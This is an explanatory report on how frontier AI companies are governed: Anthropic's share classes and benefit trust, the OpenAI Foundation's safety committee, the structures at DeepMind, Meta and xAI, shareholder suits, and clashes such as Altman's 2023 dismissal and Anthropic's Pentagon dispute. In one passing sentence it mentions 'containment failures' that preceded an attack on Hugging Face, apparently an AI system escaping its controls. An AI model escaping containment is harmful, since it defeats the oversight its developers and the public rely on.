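US authorities came closest to breaking up one of these partnerships in a case about internet search. In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. That November the Justice Department asked Mehta to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected that losing Google's investment would give OpenAI and Microsoft an advantage. In March 2025 the department dropped the demand, saying it could have unintended consequences, and asked only for advance notice of future investments. In his remedies decision that September, Mehta restricted exclusive deals to distribute Gemini but did not require Google to sell its Anthropic stake.

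Google has since invested much more in Anthropic. The main US antitrust disputes over AI safety in 2026, including the consumers' lawsuit and the argument over an exemption, were about the companies' plans to slow down together rather than their partners' shareholdings.

Forcing Google to sell its whole stake in Anthropic now would reduce Google's interest in the company but give ordinary investors many more votes, because Google's non-voting shares would generally gain votes once an unaffiliated buyer held them. People who fear pressure from shareholders might therefore prefer that Google keep its stake.

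### Whether the investments created new competitors

The cloud firms reply that they have increased competition. After the CMA's decision on Anthropic, Amazon said that its investment was "helping to spur entry and competition" (The Independent's *Competition regulator clears Amazon’s partnership with AI firm Anthropic*). The record since then largely supports this. Anthropic, which Google and Amazon helped to finance, now takes customers from their own models. Its models compete with the best from Google and OpenAI, and it probably could not have reached that position without large investors and cloud suppliers.

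But competition between models can grow while the market for computing power remains concentrated. Whether a customer chooses Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini, much of the money goes to Amazon, Google or Microsoft. These firms can afford to lose some sales of their own models if they supply computing power to the company that wins them. The investments have created real competitors to the investors' models, but not yet to their data centres.

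A new competitor could also lose its independence later. FTC staff found internal documents in which some companies recognised that a cloud firm might eventually buy its AI partner. Anthropic's size and public listing now make a purchase of Anthropic much less likely.

### Whether more competitors would make AI safer

This view and the previous one differ on whether more independent AI companies would help. They are the obvious remedy if large firms have too much power, but in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, extra teams usually make a disaster more likely.

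The disagreement is smaller for some remedies than others. Making Google sell its Anthropic stake would not change the number of competitors. Blocking a deal like Inflection's might preserve an extra lab, which would please those worried about market power but could intensify the race. Cheaper access to chips for start-ups would have a similar effect if any of them reached the frontier.

Restricting what investors can learn from their partners should appeal to both sides. In the race model with public capabilities, Google's 13.4% stake let a leading Anthropic take more precautions. But if the stake also gives Google technical information, Google can catch up, and the benefit would disappear if that information closed more than 13.4% of the gap. With the stake, a lead of 0.30 supports a safety level of 0.35, but if the lead shrinks to 0.26, the safety level falls to 0.30, the same as with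 the original lead and no stake.

Such a restriction should cover methods for building models but not evidence of danger. Rivals need to know about each other's safety tests and incidents to hold back together, and a cloud firm that runs a partner's model may notice misuse the partner has missed.

If AI companies gave outside evaluators enough access, the evaluators could also provide some independent judgement without more companies racing to build the strongest model. This would address part of the worry about concentration, but it would do nothing about prices or the power of the cloud firms.

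The conflict is sharpest when leading companies join forces, as OpenAI has promised in its charter to do with a safety-conscious rival that nears AGI. That promise is one of the most valuable a company could make if rivalry is the main danger. But keeping it would give one organisation even more control over the technology and leave one fewer competitor able to challenge its judgement, which would make matters worse if the main danger is concentrated power.

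## Who appoints directors and who can stop a release

Amazon, Google and Microsoft cannot vote to make Anthropic or OpenAI release or withhold a model. Founders, trustees and the board of a charity hold that power, and one important decision at Anthropic also involves the employees. Investors who want a different outcome have to persuade or pressure those people.

In most American companies, shareholders elect the directors, directors hire and dismiss the chief executive, and executives run the business. Executives don't need shareholders' permission to launch or delay a product. Shareholders who object can usually do little except replace the directors, so it matters who elects them. A company sets the rules for this in its charter, the founding document it files with a state. Anthropic and OpenAI both have unusual charters.

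### Anthropic's five classes of stock

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff and funds | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all holders | Yes |
| N | Mostly strategic investors, plus Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
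| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the only share | Election and removal of a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |

In the general vote, Anthropic's shareholders elect three of its seven directors and decide whatever else the company puts to them as a body. The trust elects the other four directors, so the founders' 50.1% does not give them a majority of the board. Under a narrow legal exception, Delaware lets Class N shareholders vote on a charter amendment that would damage the class's rights. This might protect Google's investment, but it gives Google no say over a model.

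According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Anthropic cannot dilute the founders' share by issuing more stock, and a founder can give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in how it is voted. All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they could do without losing that say. The founders' share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

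The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, together roughly a fifth of the class, which raises their combined share of the general vote to about 60%. Anthropic offered 980 million shares to the public in November (Anthropic, 2026). A single investor who bought all of them, for $81 billion, would have about 6% of the general vote.

Other shareholders could decide a general vote only if the founders were split. When most of the founders cannot agree on how to cast the Class F share, its vote follows the division among Class A votes. There are seven founders, so for now they can deadlock only if someone abstains. If one left, the remaining six could split evenly without an abstention.

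Investors lost formal power when Anthropic went public. Before the listing, holders of voting preferred stock, the kind that venture funds usually buy, elected one director, Yasmin Razavi, while common shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei. This account comes from *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous reading of the charter then in force. Under an earlier version of the charter, certain matters, which were listed in an unpublished agreement, needed the consent of either the investors' director or 61% of the board, or five of its seven directors. The trust's four directors could not have approved those matters alone.

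The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic asked its shareholders in September 2026 to accept the founders' new voting control. The founders' voting majority makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which do not require such companies to have a majority of independent directors. The trust's board seats are therefore the main formal check on the founders.

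### Who chooses the trustees

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was founded to give a majority of the board to people with no money at stake. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the trust as the company's main addition to the ordinary public benefit corporation, with trustees electing more directors in stages. The trust has had the right to elect four directors since February 2026.

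The trust has five seats, and existing trustees fill vacancies by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. According to Zinner, trustees serve one-year terms with no limit on renewals. Shareholders take no part in choosing them, but Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees, who then chose their successors. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in an interview for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

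At the time of the listing, one of the five places was empty. The other trustees were:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June 2026
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security and joined in October

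Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists AI safety first among the trustees' areas of expertise, but none of these four trustees made their name in that field. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Trustees mainly pick directors, so they do not have to judge models themselves, but they would still need to recognise a director who could tell a sound safety case from a weak one.

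Press accounts sometimes overstate the trust's power. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German-language version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust can stop company decisions. But Anthropic states in its prospectus that trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out. The charter in force before the listing did require Anthropic to warn the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Trustees could then try to stop the step through the directors they had elected.

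The trust's majority of four on the seven-member board is less secure than it sounds. One of the four seats requires additional approval, so the trust may be able to fill only three on its own. The trust can also lose its majority when a seat is vacant. Jay Kreps, one of its directors, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in early October, which left three directors from the trust and three from shareholders. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive broke ties as long as he was a director without a conflict of interest. This meant that for at least four months, Dario Amodei and the two other directors elected by shareholders could have outvoted the trust's three. Trustees can prevent this by filling vacancies quickly, so it is fair to criticize them for being slow to fill that seat.

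### How founders and employees can overrule the trust

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it disclosed a fail-safe that allowed large enough supermajorities of stockholders to change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would grow as the trust gained more seats, but Anthropic did not publish the percentages. Under the trust agreement, Anthropic can also enforce the trust, as can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough.

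Some critics concluded that the trust might be powerless. They imagined an activist investor buying enough shares to reach the supermajority, replacing the managers with people who cared only about profit, and selling at a higher price. Some also worried that Amazon and Google already owned a large part of the company. This worry was probably misplaced, since non-voting shares would not normally count towards a stockholder vote, but nobody outside could check without the percentages.

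loops read the charter that Anthropic filed in September 2026 and found no way for shareholders to overrule the trust there either. The trust's share could be converted into ordinary stock only if the trust agreed and several classes of shareholders approved by supermajority. loops inferred that any power to dismantle the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which was then unpublished.

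The listing introduced a different way to override the trust. As Mowshowitz summarises it, the founders will largely run Anthropic through their Class F share, and together with the employees they can overrule the trust. Employees vote on such questions through their Class E stock, which carries no claim on profits and no vote in ordinary elections but gives them a vote on specified protections in the company's structure. Neither group can therefore overrule the trust alone, even though the founders hold a majority of the general vote. The strength of this check depends on the majority required among employees and on how Anthropic distributes the Class E shares.

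This override blocks the activist's plan. Someone who bought every Class A share the founders do not own would have about 40% of the general vote and no Class E stock, and could not elect any director against the founders' wishes. Outside investors have less formal power over the trust than they appeared to have in 2023.

But the trust is supposed to watch the same people who can now overrule it. If founders and employees sided against the trustees over a delay, as Roberto Tallarita imagined, the new charter would let them win. Anthropic's structure also closely fits the law review chapter's warning about unrestrained "superstakeholders".

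A defender of the arrangement could answer that trustees who choose their own successors need some check, since otherwise no one could correct a trust that strayed from its purpose. Employees also know more about the models than outside shareholders do, and some joined because of the company's mission. If Anthropic's founders ever wanted to weaken the trust for commercial reasons, a large group of employees who opposed the change might be the only people able to stop them.

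Once the founders leave and the Class F share disappears, holders of Class A stock will elect three directors and the trust will still elect four, because its share never expires. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. Until then, the trust has a board majority only as long as the founders and staff agree not to take it away.

### OpenAI's Foundation and its two boards

The OpenAI Foundation appoints every OpenAI director through a special class of stock called Class N (Anthropic's non-voting stock has the same letter). This power does not depend on how much of the company the Foundation owns, so new investors can reduce its 26% stake without affecting its control of the board.

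Two attorneys general imposed the terms before agreeing not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company to get the Foundation's written approval before changing its stated mission, selling itself, or issuing most kinds of stock that carry a vote on directors. A public listing therefore could not give ordinary investors a vote on the board unless the Foundation agreed.

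The Foundation can, however, consent to a change of control, a change of mission or the loss of its right to appoint directors, provided it gives the California attorney general at least 21 days' notice. The notice gives the attorney general time to investigate and go to court, but no veto. The Foundation may also give up its Class N stock whenever its own board chooses. The memorandum describes the Foundation's power to appoint directors as "sole" but does not use that word for its power to remove them, so it does not rule out a removal right for other shareholders.

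A larger difficulty is the overlap between the Foundation's board and the company's, which has grown since the restructuring. Not For Private Gain (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had added David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run companies that are notable OpenAI customers, to both boards. Directors on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, but the company's own compliance officer helps provide it. Ellen Aprill, a non-profit law specialist, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

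The conditions in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gave OpenAI a year to ensure that at least two Foundation directors did not sit on the company's board. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, was the first such director. Ten months later the Foundation still had no second one, and Not For Private Gain complained about this.

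Later in September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and the safety committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later joined the US government's AI testing body. He remains a senior adviser there but will stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. He was also one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

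Christiano can attend the company's board meetings but cannot vote. His appointment met the attorneys general's deadline and one of the critics' tests, that OpenAI should choose an independent director with relevant expertise. It did little to reduce the overlap between the two boards, since most Foundation directors still sat on both. It does improve the committee, where a few well-informed people can have more influence.

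### The committee that can halt a release

OpenAI reviews major releases in two stages. First, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the model's risks and recommends safeguards, and Sam Altman, or someone acting in his place, decides whether the model is safe enough. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can then require further safeguards or halt the release, even if the model meets all the company's own risk thresholds.

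The conditions also require the company's directors and the members of the committee to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, on safety and security issues. On paper, this is stricter than the rule at Anthropic, where directors have to balance the company's public purpose against shareholders' interests even when the question is whether a model is dangerous.

What counts as a question of safety and security matters in practice. A company that plans to run fewer tests in order to launch before a competitor could present the decision as one about safety or about the product schedule. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it distinguishes the two. The committee's approval right is part of a contract between OpenAI and the Foundation. OpenAI had to give that contract to California's attorney general but had not published it by September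 2026.

Kolter testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed releases many other times. He said that nobody had resisted. This is the clearest evidence that any of these safety bodies has affected a release. But Kolter did not say how long the delays lasted or how much they cost, so it is hard to know whether the committee has yet held up anything the company badly wanted.

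The committee is also a small group of part-time directors. The Decoder listed four members in 2024: Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. All except Kolter were directors who also served on the company's board. If those three remain on the committee, they still outnumber the two independent members, Kolter and Christiano. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee had its own staff. It also did not find out whether anyone had told the committee about the containment failures that preceded the attack on Hugging Face.

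Under the agreements, Kolter can attend all the company's board and committee meetings and sees whatever safety information the board receives. What he learns this way depends on what managers tell the board. He told Fortune (2025) that the agreements largely confirmed his committee's existing position. If so, the attorneys general made an existing safeguard harder to remove but did not create a stronger one.

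### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other leading American developers have nothing comparable to Anthropic's trust or the OpenAI Foundation. At Google DeepMind, Alphabet's executives decide what to release, and Alphabet's board can overrule them. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, have held slightly more than half of Alphabet's votes through shares with ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg has a similar majority at Meta and is also its chief executive, so he can both decide on a release and re-elect the directors who are supposed to review that decision.

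xAI, now under Elon Musk's control through SpaceX, was once a public benefit corporation under Nevada law but dropped that status in 2024. All three companies have internal staff who review models, but a parent company can reorganise or dismiss those staff as it sees fit.

Outside investors have little formal power at any of the three companies, so the founders could ignore the share price for years. This protects safety against pressure from investors' votes, but the companies have nobody independent who can make the founder delay a release. The legal scholars Fan and Nguyen, in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, discuss compulsory board committees on safety and security for AI start-ups, though a committee would do little at a company where one person can replace all the committee's members.

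### Who can sue

People without a vote may still be able to go to court.

| Complaint | Who can sue | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Directors failed to balance profit, other people's interests and the public purpose | Shareholders who together own 2% of the stock, or $2 million worth if that is less and the company is listed | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Directors made no real effort to oversee a central safety risk | Any shareholder, on the company's behalf | Companies under Delaware law, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Alphabet |
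| OpenAI broke its agreement with California | The California attorney general | OpenAI |
| Foundation directors neglected its mission | The Delaware attorney general, for the public | OpenAI |
| Trustees ignored the trust's purpose | Anthropic, and groups of large, long-standing stockholders | Anthropic |

The 2% rule made such suits almost impossible while Anthropic was private. At its June 2026 valuation of $965 billion, suing shareholders would have needed a combined $19 billion or so of stock. Now that the company is listed, $2 million of stock is enough, which is about 24,100 shares at the offer price. A mid-sized fund or many of Anthropic's employees could qualify. OpenAI is still private, so at a valuation of $852 billion its shareholders would need roughly $17 billion of stock. Few investors apart from Microsoft, SoftBank and Nvidia could sue it alone.

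Listing therefore made Anthropic's directors easier to sue. A hedge fund could claim that a long delay ignored shareholders' interests, or an employee could claim that a hurried release ignored everyone else's. Both would probably lose, because Delaware law protects directors' decisions about how to balance these interests if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not decide something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." Very few decisions about when to release a model would fail that test, so the directors have wide freedom to delay a release and almost as much to hurry one.

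A hedge fund would have an even weaker case against OpenAI. The company's charter forbids directors to consider profit in a safety decision, so they cannot be at fault for neglecting it.

The second kind of suit in the table is also hard to win, but has got past the first stage. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, after contaminated products killed three people. The board had no system for learning about food safety, the company's most important risk. An AI company's directors might face a similar claim if they never heard about dangerous test results, but probably not if they heard about them and made a bad decision. SpaceX, xAI's parent, may be better protected because it moved its legal home to Texas in 2024. Texas lets listed companies set a minimum stake, of up to 3%, for shareholders who want to sue on the company's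 behalf.

The public has the strongest representation at OpenAI. Because the Foundation is a Delaware charity, Delaware's attorney general acts for its beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. California's attorney general can enforce the restructuring agreement in a San Francisco court, and OpenAI cannot end it without that attorney general's consent. At Anthropic, the trust agreement lets the company and some of its stockholders enforce it. A member of the public who thought the trustees were failing would have nobody to turn to who had a clear right to act.

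### One contested release at each company

Suppose a company's new model passes every internal test, but a minority of the staff who worked on the tests believe the tests missed something and ask for three more months. Waiting would cost the company a quarter's growth. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's growth in the third quarter of 2026 at about 45%, which works out to more than $5 billion in additional revenue.

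Anthropic's executives would probably decide whether to release a model over objections. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for them to defer to the board. The board could order them to wait, and the trust's four directors could carry that vote if they all agreed. If the board did nothing, trustees who sided with the objectors could remove directors, appoint replacements and hope that the new board acted. That would take weeks at best, whereas executives can release a model in an afternoon. The trust is better suited to a long disagreement about the company's direction than to a dispute over a single launch.

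Employees who objected to the release could do little with their Class E shares, which let them vote on the company's structure but not its products. They would need to take their concerns to a director. If they owned enough stock, they could also sue, but a suit over a model that had passed every test would be weak, and a court would be unlikely to rule before the release.

Suppose the board sides with the objectors and the share price falls. Amazon, Google and public shareholders could not reverse the decision. Founders who disagreed could replace three directors but would still be outnumbered by the trust's four. To get past those four, they would need the employees' support. In this example, most employees did not object to the release, and many would be losing savings as the share price fell. The delay would last only if enough of them thought the trust should have the final say.

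At OpenAI, Altman would decide first, after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group. The objectors' best hope would be the Safety and Security Committee, which reviews major releases beforehand and can halt one even if it has met every threshold. Its members could not lawfully give weight to the lost growth. But they could act on the objection only if they heard about it, and part-time directors without their own staff might hear about it only from the managers who wanted to proceed. If the company insisted that the dispute was about product quality, not safety, the outcome would depend on the unpublished contract.

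If the committee let the release go ahead, the Foundation could replace the company's directors, although most of them also sit on the Foundation's own board. The attorneys general could ask questions and, if OpenAI had broken its undertakings, go to court, but they could not easily punish a committee that had listened to the objectors and disagreed. Microsoft would have no vote at any stage. Its influence would come from OpenAI's leaders' concern that a missed quarter might hurt their next contract or fundraising round.

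People at Google DeepMind who objected to a release could appeal to its leaders and then to Alphabet's. Nobody outside the company would have a right to intervene, and a shareholder suit over one delayed or hurried product would almost certainly fail. A delay would hurt Alphabet's finances less than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, since most of Alphabet's revenue comes from other products. Meta could also bear a delay, but Zuckerberg would have to agree to it. At xAI, objectors would have to convince Musk.

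## Cases in which boards, founders and investors clashed

Three disputes show how well such powers work when a lot of money is at stake. DeepMind's founders tried for years to win legal independence from Google. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back. In 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms while some of its investors looked for a compromise. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI reached trial that spring, and several people involved in the 2023 dispute had to testify under oath, though the case did not settle who had been right.

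### DeepMind's attempt at independence

DeepMind's founders negotiated safeguards before they sold the company. When Google agreed to buy it in January 2014, *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported that Google had promised an ethics board for the technology. Five years later, *DeepMind and Google* (Hodson) described the contract behind that promise, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave an Ethics Board control of any core AGI technology DeepMind created. One anonymous source said the agreement had solid legal force, and another said that all three founders sat on the board.

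Neither company named the board's members, and DeepMind repeatedly declined to give The Guardian any details. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the silence, saying it was more important to set up a body meant for long-term problems well than to set it up quickly.

As DeepMind's owner, Google held all of its shares, could approve or refuse a change in its legal structure, and covered its losses, which grew from £282 million in 2017 to £477 million in 2019. The founders' leverage was mostly informal. Hodson found that many researchers felt more loyal to Demis Hassabis, the chief executive, than to Google, which would rather have them at DeepMind than at Facebook or Apple. DeepMind's scientific successes also brought Google good publicity, and Larry Page, then head of Alphabet, sympathised with its goals.

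An early dispute concerned DeepMind's health care division, which was set up to build software for British hospitals, with an independent panel to review its work. Mustafa Suleyman, the co-founder in charge, wrote in 2016 that DeepMind would never link patients' data to Google accounts or services. One panel member, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017 because he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than oversight. According to Hodson's sources, Suleyman had scoffed when Bracken asked for the powers of a non-executive director. The panel's chair disagreed with Bracken, arguing that members' freedom to speak publicly made the panel unusually strong.

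In November 2018 Google absorbed DeepMind's health division, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. DeepMind said that no contract would move to Google without the hospital's consent and that Google could not use the data for other products. Google still took over part of DeepMind's work without triggering the safeguards on AGI.

DeepMind's founders meanwhile wanted a new legal structure for the whole company. Among other options, they considered one that non-profits use, because they thought no single corporation should control such powerful technology. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that the effort had failed, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. Google objected that such a structure made no sense after all the money it had put in, according to *DeepMind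 reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. A review council made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee DeepMind's future work.

DeepMind's public statement was milder, saying that the company had explored different structures within Alphabet and still had "operational autonomy". Neither company has said publicly what became of the 2014 agreement. The agreement may still be in force, since it concerned a technology DeepMind had not yet built, or the new council may have replaced it in practice.

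There is no sign that Google threatened to cut DeepMind's funding during the talks. It didn't need to, because the founders were asking for something only Google could give. They could have resigned in protest, but Google would have kept the company and its computers.

The founders' informal leverage has since shrunk too. Suleyman left, and in August 2026 Hassabis handed over daily management to become DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. In a memo quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Hassabis presented the move as his own decision and wrote that AGI felt "close at hand". If he is right, Google and DeepMind may soon have to decide who controls AGI.

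### The five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking any investor, a power that DeepMind's founders lacked. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, chief scientist and director, had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He set them out in a 52-page memo. He confirmed in the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* that he had sent it only to the independent directors, and not to Altman or Greg Brockman, another co-founder on the board.

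On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Brockman quit in protest. Over the weekend the board discussed a merger with Anthropic, but the talks failed. Sutskever later testified that Anthropic had at first responded with "excitement", according to Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*.

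Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, and then to any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them. By Monday, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated the two men. Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman, also signed it. The board agreed to Altman's return the next day, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

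Microsoft had no vote and the staff had no right to elect directors, so neither could legally overrule the board. The directors gave in because keeping Altman out would have meant losing the company's staff, and at least three things had put them in that position.

#### What Microsoft did

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in May 2026 that he had feared a mass departure. According to Courthouse News, he said he had tried to hire Altman and Brockman partly to stop them from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. He had also tried to reassure Microsoft's customers that their services would continue.

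A collapse at OpenAI would have damaged Microsoft's products as well as its investment. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). In testimony reported by GeekWire, Nadella called the decision to back OpenAI a "one-way door" because Microsoft could not afford to build separate supercomputers for OpenAI and its own researchers.

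Microsoft needed no rights in OpenAI to offer its staff jobs. The offer meant that several hundred people could move together to a company that already owned the computers and held a licence to most of OpenAI's technology, instead of finding new employers separately and rebuilding their work from nothing. The move remained a threat at OpenAI, but four months later Microsoft completed a similar deal to hire Inflection's team.

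Microsoft also took part in choosing the next directors. Lawyers at the trial produced messages in which Altman and Microsoft executives discussed candidates. According to Republic World's *'Amateur City'*, Nadella acknowledged that he had opposed Diane Greene because of her ties to Google, where she had been an executive. Parameter reported that he supported Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined the board in 2024. Altman had suggested Desmond-Hellmann himself, so Nadella's support may have made no difference. But Microsoft was being consulted about directors it had no right to appoint, and Nadella's stated objection to Greene concerned a competitor rather than safety.

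#### What the employees stood to lose

The crisis put the planned sale of employees' shares at risk. At the valuation Thrive Capital eventually paid, shares worth $1 million a year earlier could have sold for nearly $2.8 million, but they might have been worth little if the company had collapsed.

This gave staff a strong reason to want Altman back, but nobody can tell how many signed because of it. Recent recruits with few shares signed along with people who owned millions of dollars' worth. Signing also carried little risk once most colleagues had done so. The board gave in before anyone had to carry out the threat, so nobody knows how many would have gone to Microsoft.

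#### What the board did to itself

The directors did not publicly explain the dismissal in detail while doing so could still have helped them. Nadella said he could not get clear reasons from them, and he called the situation at OpenAI "amateur city". His company had money at stake and he was a friendly witness for Altman, but employees made the same complaint about the directors.

If the directors thought that Altman had misled them, they had reason to keep the plan secret, because a warning would have given him time to organise against them. But secrecy also meant that they had not secured the support of senior staff, prepared Microsoft or settled on a lasting replacement. With that preparation, the board might still have lost, but it would have had more than a weekend to make its case.

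Stokel-Walker notes that an outside review attributed Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. The dismissal has still become a symbol of safety losing to profit. The law firm WilmerHale carried out the review for the reconstituted board, and OpenAI published only a summary.

According to Parameter, Sutskever testified that he told the board in 2023 that Altman's conduct was "not conducive" to developing safe AI. A part-time board learns about test results and safeguards mainly from executives, so directors who stop believing the chief executive also lose much of their ability to oversee safety. Still, nobody has produced evidence that the board fired Altman to stop a particular model or prevent a specific danger. The episode is good evidence that a board can lose control of a company it legally governs, but much weaker evidence of what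 investors do when a board wants to delay a release.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had misused $38 million he had donated to support a non-profit laboratory. He asked the court to remove Altman and undo OpenAI's conversion. Musk testified that Microsoft's $10 billion investment convinced him that OpenAI had abandoned its mission. OpenAI's founders replied that he had known about their commercial plans all along. By then, Musk was also competing with OpenAI through xAI.

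In 2025 Musk had tried to buy control of OpenAI instead, with an unsolicited offer of $97 billion, but the board turned it down. As the board of a charity, it owed no duties to shareholders, unlike Twitter's directors when Musk bid for that company. The non-profit had the legal power to refuse, and it helped that OpenAI's managers and main investors also opposed the bid.

The trial took place in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. The jury first had to decide whether Musk had sued in time. After less than two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors found that he had not, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit*. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it on 18 May and dismissed the claims. The case therefore ended before the jury could consider the merits, as Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk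 lawsuit* reports.

No court has therefore ruled on the main question, which is whether OpenAI's leaders broke a duty to its donors when they built a commercial company on a charity's work. Musk vowed to appeal. The judge suggested that this would be difficult, because when the time limit ran out was a question of fact and "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's answer, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

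OpenAI still gained a practical advantage. Three weeks later it announced that it had filed confidential paperwork for a share listing, and ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) described the victory as one of the things that had cleared the way. Donors who want to hold an AI company to its founding promises now know they must act early, possibly before they can tell whether the company will keep them.

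### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In Anthropic's dispute, the pressure came from a customer with government powers, the Pentagon, which had signed a $200 million contract with the company in July 2025. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. Defence officials argued that Anthropic's exceptions were unnecessary because those uses were already illegal.

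The Pentagon could threaten to cancel its contract with Anthropic or to invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. It could also threaten to name Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would stop military suppliers from using Claude, at least in their defence work. Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February 2026, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation the next day. As he did so, his technology chief was on the phone to Anthropic, proposing that it allow some analysis of bulk data on Americans, according to a person quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products within six months.

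The contract was worth only about 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, but the designation threatened far more. Businesses supplied about 80% of that revenue, and Hegseth said government contractors would have to stop using Claude in all their work. Anthropic replied that the law let him restrict only defence contracts. Axios calculated in *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) that more than 200 investors had put over $60 billion into the company, half of it in February.

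#### What the investors did

Most of the large investors stayed quiet in public. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, met Hegseth and declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up, according to *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026). Amazon had reasons to want both sides satisfied, because Anthropic was the largest user of Amazon's AI chips and supplied the Pentagon with models for classified work through Amazon's cloud.

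The silence does not necessarily mean that investors were unconcerned. One investor told Albergotti that speaking up might inflame the dispute, and another said that Anthropic had asked them to say nothing. Amazon and Nvidia also belong to the Information Technology Industry Council, which wrote to Hegseth on 4 March to express concern about the designation, without naming Anthropic.

Investors were more active in private. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported that Amodei had discussed the matter with Jassy and other backers, and that the venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq had been in touch with his executives. Some investors approached their contacts in the Trump administration. Investors told the company they still supported it but asked for a solution. Several were annoyed that Amodei had antagonised officials, and one person blamed "an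 ego and diplomacy problem".

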